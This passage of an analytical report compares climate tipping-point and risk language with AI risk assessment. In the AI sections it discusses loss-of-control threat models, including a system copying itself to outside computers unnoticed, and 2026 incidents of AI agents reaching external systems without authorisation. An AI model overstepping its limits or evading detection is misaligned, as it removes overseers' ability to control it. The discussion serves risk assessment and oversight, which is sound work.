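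Longer records exist only for indirect measures. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) used sea surface temperatures south of Greenland since 1870 to estimate that the AMOC would collapse around the middle of this century, with a 95% range of 2025 to 2095. *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components from historical data* (Ben-Yami and colleagues, 2024) applied the same kind of method to several other temperature records and got dates from 2050 to 8065. The first study's range left out most of this uncertainty because it assumed that one stretch of ocean surface represents the whole circulation and that the old measurements are comparable with modern ones. Its result is a reason to measure the AMOC better, but it is too uncertain to predict when a collapse would happen.

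Some kinds of tipping may give hardly any warning. If a system tips because its cause changes too fast, or because of a random push, it need not slow down first. Ice sheets respond so slowly that the usual indicators might fail for them as well. At the workshop, the climate scientist Ricarda Winkelmann therefore suggested also watching for precursors, physical steps that could lead to the larger change. For an ice shelf, one could be a period with enough surface meltwater to force cracks open. Using precursors requires an understanding of the mechanism but not a long statistical record.

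### The case against "tipping points"

Kopp and colleagues think researchers should organise less of their work around tipping points, partly on scientific grounds. More than 2,200 papers now apply the idea to subjects as different as ocean currents, electric cars and food waste, and Kopp and colleagues doubt that one concept can add much to the understanding of all of them. Social change that looks sudden often results from many events over decades. Calling the last event the tipping point hides the earlier ones and can make the outcome seem inevitable.

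They also argue that the term is a poor guide to policy. Interviews and surveys suggest that many climate negotiators in 2017 confused tipping points with the temperature targets they had agreed to. If people believe catastrophe begins at 1.5°C, and nothing dramatic happens when the world passes it, they may trust scientists less. Others may decide it is too late to act. For most tipping points, it is also unclear what a government would do differently if it knew one was near, apart from cutting emissions faster or trying to cool the planet artificially.

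The evidence about how people respond to the term is thin, and the paper offers many of its claims as hypotheses for others to test. It cites a survey in which the British public knew less about tipping points than about climate change in general, and had more doubts about society's ability to respond to them. In an experiment, however, people who read about tipping points and people who read about gradual change did not differ significantly in how controllable they thought climate change was. That result gives little support to either the fear that the term discourages people or the hope that it motivates them.

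Tim Lenton, a climate scientist at the University of Exeter who helped establish the concept, told Grist that the paper misrepresented efforts to clarify the term and could leave readers with the false impression that tipping points do not exist. In his experience, the idea helps people understand the risks. His concern about a false impression is only partly fair, since Kopp and colleagues call many of the underlying changes important and object mainly to grouping them under one label. But someone who saw only the headline could easily get that impression.

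Börner and Dijkstra accept that loose definitions cause confusion, and warn that tipping theory could decline like catastrophe theory, a mathematical fashion of the 1970s that lost favor after people applied it too freely. But they argue that the mathematics already covers cases such as the AMOC, where the outcome depends on the speed of change or on chance. In these cases the tipping point is a boundary in the state of the system rather than a fixed temperature. This answers the objection about thresholds but not the one about communication, because few readers of a policy summary will think of a tipping point this way.

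Other researchers still want a common framework. *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems* (Abrams, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) combines ideas from climate science, ecology and the social sciences. Avit Bhowmik, who contributed to the work, agrees that people do not always define the concept clearly and that this makes real risks harder to identify (Karlstad University, *New research clarifies tipping points across systems*, 2026).

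The simplest and most useful proposal by Kopp and colleagues is that scientists should name the property they mean, and call an outcome abrupt, irreversible or self-reinforcing only where they have evidence for that property. The revised definitions from the Paris workshop partly meet this standard, though they keep the word "tipping".

### Self-reinforcing progress in AI research

If AI systems help researchers to build better AI systems, which then help even more, progress in AI reinforces itself. This is the mechanism behind the fastest path in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and behind the plot of *AI 2027*. A feedback of this kind does not necessarily run away, however. Suppose people make a discovery that speeds up research by 10%, and that every speed-up leads to a further one that is g times as large. Then

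total speed-up = 10% × (1 + g + g² + …) = 10% ÷ (1 − g), if g is below 1.

With g = 0.5 the total is 20%, and with g = 0.9 it is 100%. In both cases the feedback amplifies the discovery and then dies out. If g is 1 or more, each speed-up is at least as large as the one before, and progress accelerates until something else limits it, such as a shortage of chips or the time that experiments take. The threshold is g = 1, so an assessor needs to know how strong the feedback is as well as whether it exists. In the climate, for example, warmer air holds more water vapour, which causes further warming, but this feedback is not strong enough to make the warming run away.

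The value of g could also change. It would fall if the remaining discoveries were harder to make, and rise if AI systems took over tasks that had been slowing researchers down. A company cannot determine g by measuring the share of its programming done by AI, because programming may not be what limits the pace of research.

The test that Börner and Dijkstra used on the AMOC suggests a better approach, though they leave its use on social and technical systems to future work. An assessor would first estimate how fast AI should improve given the growth in computing power, spending and the number of researchers. Evidence of tipping would be progress that stayed faster than these inputs could explain, along with a demonstration that AI's own contribution to research had caused the difference. Rapid progress alone would not be enough, since it might be an ordinary response to rapidly growing inputs.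 As with the climate, the test can confirm that a system has tipped only after it has settled into its new regime, which may be too late to be useful.

### Irreversibility and loss of control

Loss of control has a different combination of properties. The table compares the two cases.

| Property | AI systems that speed up AI research | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Yes, if g can reach 1 | Unknown, and probably different for each system and its safeguards |
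| Self-reinforcing | Yes, but of uncertain strength | Possibly, if a system uses its access to gain more |
| Abrupt | Only if the feedback is strong | Not necessarily |
| Irreversible | Not in itself, since people could stop the research | Yes, or nearly so, by definition |

Irreversibility makes loss of control so serious, and it is already part of the definition. Calling loss of control a "tipping point" would also suggest a single threshold and a sudden change, for which there is much less evidence. Companies and governments could also lose control gradually, as they hand one decision after another to AI systems and forget how to manage without them. Readers told to watch for a sudden break might overlook this. An assessment should also give a timescale, since regaining control after a week of disruption is very different from regaining it after a decade.

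The distinction between a policy target and a physical threshold also applies to AI. AI companies set capability levels at which they promise stronger safeguards. Like the 1.5°C target, these levels are choices about when to act, and a system just below a level is not known to be safe.

A credible early warning could be more useful for AI than for the climate. A government that learned the AMOC was close to collapse could do little to stop it quickly, because the ocean responds slowly to lower emissions. But if a company learned that it was about to lose control of an AI system, it could stop training the system the same day, as long as it still had control.

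In several incidents in 2026, AI agents reached external systems without authorisation. These incidents fit the idea of a precursor better than that of a statistical early warning, because nobody has a long series of comparable measurements in which to look for slower recovery. Most accounts of losing control of an AI system require it to act beyond the limits its developers set, and the incidents are evidence that some systems can and sometimes do. But a system can overstep its limits without escaping human control, which would also require it to avoid detection or resist being shut down, and to keep doing so. The incidents therefore make an early step in such a storyline more credible, but are much weaker evidence for the last step.

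The time developers take to notice that an agent has exceeded its limits, stop it and repair the damage would be more informative than a count of incidents alone. Better monitoring would raise the count, and so could wider use. If companies ran ten times as many agents and recorded five times as many incidents, the rate per agent would have halved. If the response time kept growing for incidents of similar difficulty, the trend would resemble the slower recovery that climate scientists look for in the AMOC. But a reassuring record on older models might give no sign of a change, because a new model can differ sharply from the one before it.

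## What "cannot be ruled out" claims and what readers hear

AR6 uses the phrase "cannot be ruled out" for many of the grave outcomes it discusses. Allan and colleagues applied it to ice-sheet collapse, abrupt changes in ocean circulation, forest dieback and a series of large volcanic eruptions. AI companies have since used almost the same words about their own models. The phrase is not on the IPCC's likelihood scale, so readers have to work out for themselves how strong a claim it is.

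### Three possible meanings

Someone who says that an outcome cannot be ruled out may mean that:

- it contradicts nothing we know;
- a known process could cause it;
- it is probable enough to deserve attention.

When a patient has fallen on her wrist and her doctor says a fracture "cannot be ruled out", the doctor means that a fracture is probable enough to justify an X-ray. The doctor also cannot rule out an undiscovered bone disease, but only in the sense that no evidence contradicts it, and the doctor would have no reason to mention it.

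AR6's cases all go beyond mere consistency with the evidence. The table gives the main grounds for taking each one seriously.

| Outcome | Grounds |
|---|---|
| Sea level rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 | Known ice-sheet processes could cause it |
| Abrupt AMOC collapse | A known feedback could cause it, and it happened in the distant past |
| Several large eruptions within a few decades | It has happened before |
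| Some compound extreme events | They are rare today and will become more frequent with warming |
| Warming above the very likely range | The range leaves up to 10% of the probability outside it |

Only the warming case comes with a rough probability. Yet Allan and colleagues added that all low-likelihood outcomes "are part of risk assessment", which tells planners that these outcomes deserve attention. An outcome can belong in a risk assessment without a stated probability because risk also depends on how much harm the outcome would do.

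The confidence ratings attached to "cannot be ruled out" can confuse readers. Allan and colleagues had low confidence in a sea level rise approaching 2 metres, but high confidence that strongly increased melting in Antarctica cannot be ruled out. The low rating applies to the projected amount, and the high rating to the claim that such melting is possible. They also found only "limited evidence" for outcomes in which unstable ice sheets would greatly increase Antarctica's ice loss for centuries. These statements are compatible because the less scientists know about a process, the harder it is to exclude its worst results, which means that ignorance alone can justify the phrase.

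### A test for using the phrase

A sceptic can therefore object that almost nothing can be ruled out. No measurement excludes the possibility that an unknown microbe will use up most of the ocean's oxygen by 2100, for example, but an assessment that listed every such possibility would be useless. If "cannot be ruled out" applies to the microbe as well as the ice sheet, a government learns nothing about either from the phrase.

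The objection is right about the words but not about the way AR6 used them, since its authors had reasons to single out the ice sheets. An assessment can make such reasons explicit by using the phrase only if its authors can do three things:

1. describe a process that could cause the outcome, or identify a past case of it;
2. report that they looked for something that would prevent it, within a stated period and under stated conditions, and did not find it;
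3. name evidence that would lead them to withdraw the statement.

The microbe fails at the first step because nobody can describe how it would work. Ice-cliff collapse passed in 2021 because scientists had proposed a process, they knew of nothing that would reliably stop it, and better simulations could have changed their minds. Later simulations of Thwaites Glacier did weaken the case for runaway collapse there this century.

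Applying the test would also improve some of AR6's wording. The sea level statement gives a date and an emissions scenario, but the forest dieback statement gives neither, so a reader cannot tell whether it concerns the next 30 years or the next 300.

A good writer can invent a process that leads to almost any disaster, so much depends on the search for obstacles that would stop it. If an AI storyline has a system copying itself to outside computers, the search should examine where the system would find enough computing power and why nobody would notice the cost. Finding no obstacle is informative only if the search was thorough, so the assessment should say who searched and how thoroughly.

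A drawback of the test is that it excludes surprises. In the early 1980s, scientists expected a gradual loss of ozone and knew of no process that would open a hole over Antarctica each spring, so an ozone hole would have failed the test shortly before it was discovered. An assessment can warn in general terms that such surprises are possible, but it cannot usefully list them.

### When the calculation may be wrong

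Sometimes an expert does claim to have ruled out a catastrophe, or to have shown that its probability is tiny. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) argues that we should rarely accept such a figure as it stands. An estimate of one in a billion assumes that the argument behind it is sound. If the argument has a hidden flaw, the risk could be much higher.

Let X mean that the catastrophe occurs and A mean that the argument is sound. Then

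P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

P(X|A) is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound, which is the figure in the report. P(X|not A) is the probability if the argument is flawed. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw, and a 1% risk of catastrophe if there is one. The second term is then

0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001, or one in 100,000.

The first term adds only about one in a billion. The total is therefore about ten thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the report is wrong. Ord and colleagues assumed a lower risk, one in a thousand, if the argument is flawed, and still got a total of just over one in a million.

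Error rates in research and medicine suggest that a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is a reasonable estimate. Ord and colleagues cited an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so serious errors are probably more common. They also found that hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of drug administrations, although a mistake can kill the patient. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

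An argument can fail in its theory, in the model that applies the theory, or in the calculation. Ord and colleagues treated errors of calculation as independent of the other two, which gives

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct).

If each of the argument's three parts has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, the chance of a flaw somewhere in the argument is about three in a thousand. A team that checks only its arithmetic has checked one of those parts.

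When the calculated risk is moderate, a flaw could just as easily make the true risk lower as higher. But a calculated risk of one in a billion has hardly any room to fall, so almost any correction raises it. For the same reason, the argument matters little for larger risks, such as Ord and colleagues' example of a 10% risk that might become 10.001%.

A second argument can reduce the problem considerably if it does not share the first one's mistakes. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The 34 climate models in which the AMOC survived extreme warming are not 34 independent arguments, because they may all make the circulation too stable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance they share this fault and, if they do, a 20% chance of collapse this century. The risk of collapse is then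 at least 2%, even if no model shows one.

The weak point of the formula is P(X|not A), which is usually a guess. A careless user could set it at 1% for any disaster, including the microbe, and conclude that nothing can have a probability below one in 100,000. But finding an error in a proof that the microbe is impossible would not be a reason to expect the microbe. A failed safety argument is more worrying when a known process could then cause the harm, so the test for using "cannot be ruled out" is useful here too.

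For AI, the formula mainly limits how much a low risk estimate should reassure us. If a company calculated a one-in-a-billion chance that its system would escape human control, how far we could trust that figure would depend mostly on whether the company's tests and assumptions were sound. Two safety teams that relied on the same tests would not provide independent arguments. The formula does not show that the risk is high, and one in 100,000 is still a small chance. But even a correction this small can matter, because with about 8 billion people alive, a one-in-100,000 chance of extinction amounts to 80,000 deaths on average.

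### The phrase in AI companies' safety policies

Anthropic's safety policy sets capability thresholds for its models and requires stronger safeguards once a model reaches one. One threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic explained in 2025 that the policy also required these safeguards if the company had not yet determined that a model was "sufficiently far below" the threshold.

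In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards, which it had not used for any earlier model. These included classifiers, which are AI systems that watch conversations and block help with biological weapons, and tighter protection against theft of the model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states that the company "could not rule out the need" for them. Opus 4 had clearly outperformed its predecessor on some tests related to biological weapons, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic was still investigating whether Opus 4 needed the safeguards, and said it might return to a lower safety level if not.

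"Could not rule out" was informative because Anthropic could rule some things out. It had judged the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to be far enough below the threshold, and it determined that Opus 4 did not need the even stricter Level 4 safeguards.

OpenAI used the phrase in a similar way for its Astra model. After several days of internal tests and expert assessments, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI expanded its testing, paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, and planned to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards.

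OpenAI's wording became firmer as the evidence came in. On 18 August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the critical threshold. By 1 September, the company believed that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a suitably equipped model at this level can, without step-by-step human direction, find previously unknown security holes and work out how to break into many well-defended systems. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra was the first model at this level that OpenAI planned to release.

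| | AR6 on ice sheets | AI companies on their models |
|---|---|---|
| What cannot be ruled out | A future event | A capability the model may already have |
| What follows from saying so | Nothing automatically | Stronger safeguards or more testing |
| How the question could be settled | Decades of research and observation | Further tests, possibly within weeks |

The meaning of the phrase depends on the consequences of using it. In a safety policy, "we cannot rule it out" means that the company has not met its burden of proof and must take precautions. Anyone who knows the policy can work out roughly how much doubt triggers them. AR6 has no such rule for the phrase, because the IPCC leaves decisions to governments. The IPCC also faces few consequences for using the phrase too freely, whereas a company that uses it may have to delay a product. That gives the company a reason not to use the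 phrase lightly, but also a reason to avoid it when it applies.

The companies' statements also concern capabilities, which are only one condition for a catastrophe. A model that can break into well-protected systems may never do so, and most break-ins would cause far less harm than mass death. A reader who sees "OpenAI cannot rule out critical capabilities" beside "scientists cannot rule out human extinction" could easily take the first statement as evidence that extinction is close.

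Companies' later findings may also change how people interpret the phrase. OpenAI went from "cannot rule out" to "meets" in 25 days. If this happened often, readers would learn that "we cannot rule it out" usually means "probably yes". They could reasonably apply that lesson to companies' test results but not to AI catastrophe, since no series of tests will settle that question within a month. There are too few cases so far to say what usually follows the phrase. When Anthropic used it in May 2025, for example, it left open the possibility that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

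### How people understood the climate terms

At the Met Office, Macneill, Martin and colleagues studied how people understand the climate vocabulary while developing the glossary that recommends "high-impact climate possibilities" (*An Up-HILL Battle*). They first consulted British government officials, through an online workshop with 16 people, interviews with four, and a later workshop with 20. The officials often misread "low likelihood", or confused it with how soon something might happen or how confident scientists were, particularly for the AMOC.

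The researchers then ran four focus groups with Met Office staff. They emailed about 1,000 employees, 69 responded, and 29 took part in 90-minute sessions. Participants chose pictures they associated with "tipping point", wrote down their reactions to six terms, and discussed them.

They also worked in eight smaller teams on a matching exercise. Each team received 12 cards, with a scientific and a dictionary definition for each of the six terms but not the terms themselves. The teams had to pair the definitions and guess the terms.

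| Term | Teams that paired the definitions | Teams that also guessed the term |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Threshold | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Tipping point | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Irreversible | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Collapse | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Shutdown | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

No team paired more than four of the six terms correctly, and half got only one or two right. "Collapse" caused trouble because its card gave the scientific definition as "a very weak state", while people thought of something falling down. One participant objected that a collapse comes long after a weak state. Macneill and colleagues counted 79 uses of the word in AR6's Working Group I report, which never defines it. They now advise against using "collapse" or "shutdown" for changes in the physical climate.

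In their written reactions, people associated "abrupt" with "sudden" 26 times, although scientists may use it for a change that takes a century. For "tipping point", the most common associations were "point of no return" (12) and "irreversible" (11), although under AR6's definition such changes are often, but not always, irreversible. Participants repeatedly asked about timescales. Some felt misled when they learned that scientists call a change irreversible if recovery takes much longer than the period of interest.

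The matching exercise probably exaggerates the difficulty. The card for "shutdown" described the flow of water in technical units, so unsurprisingly nobody paired it with a dictionary definition about closing a business. Real readers also see the words in a sentence, usually with some explanation. Macneill and colleagues acknowledged that participants may have stressed context so much because the exercises had deliberately left it out.

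The sample is a bigger limitation. All 29 participants worked for a weather service and volunteered because the subject interested them. Some were climate scientists, who tended to speak with authority while others held back. The results cannot be used to estimate the share of the public that misunderstands a term. The public could plausibly do worse than weather service staff, but the study did not test this. One group also lost about 30 minutes to a fire alarm, and the preprint had not completed peer review when it appeared in July 2026.

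The focus groups showed that people who don't fully understand a scientific term fall back on its everyday meaning. They did not cover "cannot be ruled out" or any other expression of probability, so they don't show what probability someone has in mind after reading AR6's headline. The researchers also did not test whether people understand the new glossary better than the old terms.

Research on tipping-point messages has mostly examined attitudes. Macneill and colleagues reviewed earlier work, including a study of risk perceptions in Norway, and found no evidence that such messages make people see climate change as a greater risk, feel more able to act, or do more about it. The experiment described by Kopp and colleagues also found no significant effect. These results do not show that people understood the messages, because someone could take "tipping point" to mean certain disaster and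 still be no more worried than before.

Specialists have no ready answer when people ask how likely these outcomes are. At the Paris workshop in November 2025, WCRP and IPCC held sessions on communicating with non-specialists. Participants suggested explaining an event in three parts: what scientists know, what is less certain and what they are doing about it. But their list of unanswered questions included how to respond when people ask "How likely are they to happen?" A reader who is told "we cannot rule it out" learns only that the probability is not zero.

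### Which findings may apply to AI

People very probably rely on everyday meanings when they read about AI too, since this tendency comes from how people read and not from anything special about the climate. "Loss of control" may remind them of a car skidding on ice, which is sudden and soon over. An AI assessment can likely use the same remedy, which is to state the timescale beside the term and explain what people could no longer do.

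Officials who work on AI may well also mistake "low likelihood" for a statement about timing or confidence, as officials who work on climate policy have. The evidence for this is weaker, because it comes from a few dozen conversations on one subject.

Emotional reactions are harder to predict. In the picture exercise, 25 of the 29 participants chose images or gave explanations with a clearly negative tone. Readers bring different associations to AI, from films about killer robots to a helpful program they use at work, and these could make the same words sound more alarming or less believable. Trust may also differ, since readers can draw different conclusions from the same sentence depending on whether it was written by an international panel of scientists or a company with a product to sell.

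None of the studies described here tested what people understand when they read that AI catastrophe "cannot be ruled out". A researcher could test this by randomly giving people one of three versions of the same paragraph. One would use that phrase, another would say that the probability is not well known, and a third would add the process that could cause the catastrophe and the evidence that would count against it. Readers would then say what probability they thought the writer had in mind, and whether they thought the writer had estimated one. Some could first read a company's statement that it cannot rule out a dangerous capability, to see whether this changes their answers. To reliably detect a difference between 40% and 50% of readers making a given mistake, the researcher would need about 400 people for each version.

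## Whether an assessment should withhold a probability

AR6 gave no probability for several of the outcomes it could not rule out. Readers naturally want one, so an assessment that withholds it needs a good reason. The case for withholding has three premises:

1. No available method gives a reliable number.
2. An unreliable number misleads people more than no number does.
3. People can make decisions without one.

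The argument needs all three. If a rough number did little harm, for instance, an assessment might as well publish it with a warning. And if governments could not decide without a number, they would take one from a less careful source.

### Whether a reliable number exists

Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire from millions of past cases. For ice-sheet collapse or AI catastrophe, a probability would have to come from models or expert judgement.

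Model results can depend heavily on assumptions that nobody can check. In *Towards the incorporation of tipping elements in global climate risk management*, researchers calculated the chance of passing the thresholds for losing the Greenland ice sheet and Arctic summer sea ice. They had to assume a probability distribution for each threshold, although nobody knows the right one, and their results changed when they tried a different shape. In one version they treated every value between 1°C and 4°C as equally likely for Greenland. On that assumption, the chance that the threshold lies below 2°C is

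(2 − 1) ÷ (4 − 1) = 33%.

A bell curve centred on 2.5°C with a standard deviation of 0.5°C puts nearly all its probability in the same range but gives only a 16% chance that the threshold is below 2°C, so changing only the shape of the distribution halves the estimated risk.

Expert judgement has other problems. *Economic analysis of adaptive strategies for flood risk management under climate change* considers the Delphi method, in which experts typically revise their answers over several rounds after seeing the others' answers. Many climate experts refuse to take part in such surveys, and those who do often disagree too much to settle on a single probability distribution. The refusals may also bias the result if those who decline are the ones who think the question has no good answer.

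Some statisticians reply that a probability can simply express how strongly a person believes something, so anyone who would accept a bet at certain odds has one, even if they would rather not state it. This is a fair point about individuals, but an assessment reports what the evidence supports, on behalf of a whole field, and a specialist's betting odds don't show that.

The IPCC used to assign probabilities more freely. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (Lempert et al., 2024) reports that the guidance for the Third Assessment Report in 2001 tied each level of confidence to a range of probabilities, such as 0–5% for very low confidence and 33–67% for medium. The 2010 guidance keeps confidence and probability on separate scales.

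Nobody has a reliable point probability (a single number such as 5%) for ice-sheet collapse or AI catastrophe, but experts may still be able to defend a less exact numerical statement.

### Intervals as a middle course

Kriegler, Hall and colleagues (2009), in *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, asked 43 scientists for probability intervals, instead of single numbers, for major changes in the AMOC, the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, the Amazon rainforest and El Niño. An expert who answers "5% to 40%" claims that the probability lies in that range, but not that 20% is a better estimate than 10%.

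Although the experts disagreed widely, their answers implied a risk that was not small. From these answers, Kriegler and colleagues derived a cautious lower bound for the chance of triggering at least one of the five changes, which was 16% for warming of 2–4°C above the 2000 level and 56% for warming of more than 4°C.

Researchers can combine lower bounds even if they do not know how the events affect one another. Suppose that experts put the chance of three events at no less than 5%, 10% and 20%. The chance that at least one occurs cannot be below 20%, because it includes every case in which the third event occurs. If the events are independent, it is at least

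1 − (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80) = 32%.

A government could act on the 20% without waiting for anyone to settle whether the events are independent.

Critics object that if an expert cannot defend 5%, no one should trust "2% to 12%" either, because the ends of an interval are also numbers. An interval does not remove this problem, but it makes errors less harmful. An unsure expert can widen it, and a small mistake at either end changes a decision only if the decision depends on a value near that end. Intervals can also go out of date. According to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *The odds of tipping*, some of the higher estimates for West Antarctica may have reflected recent discoveries that glaciers sped up after nearby ice shelves broke apart.

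An assessment can also publish many experts' answers without merging them. This shows how much the experts disagree, whereas an interval shows how uncertain one person is. If half of a panel says 1% and the other half says 30%, the average is 15.5%, which nobody on the panel believes. Readers who see all the answers can tell that the panel is split and ask why.

| Form of the estimate | What it shows | Main weakness |
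|---|---|---|
| Point probability | One best guess | Hides doubt and disagreement |
| Interval from one expert | That expert's doubt | The ends are also matters of judgement |
| Published answers of many experts | Disagreement between experts | Depends on who took part |

Lempert and colleagues cite critics who think the IPCC uses intervals too little. AR6 could reasonably have used more of them for ocean currents and ice sheets, where experts rely on much of the same physics. Intervals would help less with AI catastrophe. AI researchers' estimates of its probability have ranged from 0% to 100%, and an interval that included them all would exclude nothing. Trimming the extremes would mean deciding whose views to leave out. For AI, publishing the whole spread of estimates is more honest than presenting an interval as the assessment's own.

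### False precision and the danger of silence

A 5% based on a century of insurance records looks the same as a 5% based on a show of hands. People who copy the number into a headline or a spreadsheet usually leave out any warning about its basis. Lempert and colleagues add that when policy depends on experts agreeing about the future, experts have an incentive to sound more certain than they are. If the prediction fails, people may stop trusting the experts.

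An assessment that gives no number may leave readers thinking that the chance is zero. In a computer analysis, omitted outcomes can actually be given zero probability. *When tails wag the decision* (Garner and Keller, 2017) compared the climate sensitivities of 43 complex climate models with 23 other published distributions of climate sensitivity, and used simple models to convert them into sea level rise by 2100 under very high emissions. The complex models gave a range of 0.81 to 1.12 metres, while the other distributions together ran from 0.13 to 1.25 metres. An analyst who used only the complex models would have given zero probability to values outside their range, although between 8.5% and 91.8% of the probability in the other distributions lay there.

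Most of the missing probability was at the low end, so the exercise does not show that the models left out a large chance of disaster. But even a small omission at the high end matters to engineers, who may design a sea wall to fail less than once in a thousand years. A planner who enters only AR6's likely range for sea level into a design program also leaves out the high end. Lempert and colleagues explain that AR6 tried to prevent this by printing its low-confidence projections beside the likely ranges in its main tables and figures.

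Readers can also assume that an outcome with no stated probability is likely. The IPCC's Special Report on Emissions Scenarios (2000) did not say which of its scenarios were most likely, despite pressure to do so, on the grounds that any answer would mislead. Many readers later treated the highest scenario in a newer set as the expected future. What readers assume probably depends on how prominently an outcome appears. They may ignore it if it appears only in a footnote, and expect it if it appears in every dramatic chart.

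Withholding a probability is safer than publishing a bad one only if the assessment says it has withheld the probability, explains why, and gives the outcome enough space that readers won't overlook it.

### Whether IPCC caution led to neglect

*Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) argued that the IPCC gives the worst outcomes too little space, and that scientists know dangerously little about how climate change could cause societies to collapse or even humans to go extinct. It cited text analyses showing that IPCC reports give too little coverage to warming of 3°C or above, given its likelihood. It attributed this to the focus on the 1.5°C and 2°C targets, a scientific culture that avoids drama, and the IPCC's need for consensus. None of the IPCC's 14 special reports had dealt with catastrophic climate change, and the paper proposed one that would.

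Benjamin Preston, a RAND researcher who helped lead chapters of two IPCC assessments, made a similar complaint in Modern Diplomacy's *IPCC's Next Assessment Needs to Tackle the Complexities of Catastrophic Risk*. He suggested that authors may avoid the word "catastrophic" because it involves a value judgement, because they are holding back, or because they lack agreed terms for different scales of harm.

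In *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022) agreed that scientists should study such outcomes but denied that scientists had neglected them. They calculated that the highest emissions scenarios, which they considered implausible, made up about half of all scenario mentions in the IPCC's last two reports on impacts. They also warned that exaggerated fears can do harm. In the 1960s and 1970s, mistaken predictions of disastrous overpopulation contributed to forced sterilisation in several countries.

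Kemp, Xu and colleagues answered in *Reply to Burgess et al* (2022) that counting scenarios does not measure how well anyone has studied catastrophe. A study can assume very high emissions and still look only at, say, wheat yields. Moderate warming could also be catastrophic if societies were fragile or responded badly. The team noted that research on nuclear winter, an equally frightening subject, had encouraged disarmament rather than dictatorship.

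They then offered a calculation. Disaster could arise at any of five stages: emissions, the climate's response, the impacts, the fragility of societies, and people's reactions. If each stage has a 99% chance of going without catastrophe and the stages are independent, the chance of catastrophe is

1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%.

The 99% is an assumption, and with 99.9% the answer would be 0.5%. They acknowledged that the stages are not independent. If the stages tended to fail together, and each still had a 1% chance of failing, the total would be below 4.9% and could be as low as 1%. The calculation shows how small chances add up. People could easily quote the 5% out of context, but it would be a mistake to treat it as an estimate of the risk.

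Both sides were partly right. The scenarios that researchers have since prepared for AR7 leave out the very high emissions that Burgess and colleagues criticised, though the new High scenario still leads to more warming than the one they proposed as a plausible upper case. Kemp and colleagues found little research on how famine, war and disease might combine, and heavy use of a high-emissions scenario is no substitute for that research.

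Stott, Lo and colleagues (2026) repeated the complaint in February 2026 in *We need a global assessment of avoidable climate change risks*, published in *Nature*. They pointed out that no international body had ever commissioned a global assessment of climate risk. The IPCC, they wrote, concentrates on what scientists know with the greatest confidence, whereas a risk assessment starts with what could do serious damage. They suggested that the United Nations Secretary-General could appoint a council to carry out a global risk assessment. Rowan Sutton, one of the two senior authors, acknowledged in a University of Reading (2026) statement, *Update climate change risks list to avoid worst impacts*, that political obstacles and problems with sharing data had so far prevented such an assessment.

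Stott and colleagues would withhold a probability only where scientists cannot quantify it, and would give qualitative information there instead. They also propose choosing a level of harm, such as 5 metres of sea level rise, and showing how the chance of reaching it changes over time. This makes clear that an outcome at the edge of the range for 2100 may be near the middle of the range for a later century.

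Their own example shows how hard it is to resist publishing a number. They plotted "illustrative probabilities" that the sea will exceed the limits of London's defences, while explaining that nobody can yet robustly quantify precise probabilities. Many readers will forget that explanation when they remember the curve. Their worst case also relies on the ice-cliff model from AR6, despite the later evidence against it.

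The neglect these critics describe came mostly from what scientists chose to study and what the IPCC chose to emphasise. A probability for ice-sheet collapse would not have produced the missing research on famine. The same neglect could occur with AI if an assessment carefully estimated a 5% probability of catastrophe but never examined how the catastrophe would come about.

### Decision making under deep uncertainty

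An engineer designing a sea wall must choose its height even when scientists disagree. In its sea level guidance, the California Ocean Protection Council (2017) told planners that waiting for scientific certainty was "neither a safe nor prudent option". Decision making under deep uncertainty is a group of methods for making such choices.

Analysts usually predict the future and then choose the best policy for it. Those who use the newer methods start with a policy and look for the conditions under which it would fail. They test it against many plausible futures, and they prefer a policy that does reasonably well in most of them to one that is ideal for a single forecast. They also favour plans that people can change as they learn more. If they use probabilities for the scenarios at all, they generally do so at the end, when someone has to choose a policy.

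When planning London's flood defences in the Thames estuary, the Environment Agency expected the highest water levels to rise by about 0.9 metres by 2100, but also tested its options against a high-end value of 2.7 metres, for which it had no reliable probability. It worked out a sequence of measures, from repairing and raising walls to building a new barrier, rather than building for 2.7 metres straight away. It also checked that the larger measures would still be possible if the sea rose faster than expected. Stott and colleagues put the limit of the present barrier system at a 3-metre rise in peak water levels, and the limit for any defences at about 5 metres.

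Such a plan needs a rule for when to act. Work on a new barrier has to begin when

remaining margin = rate of rise × time needed to plan and build.

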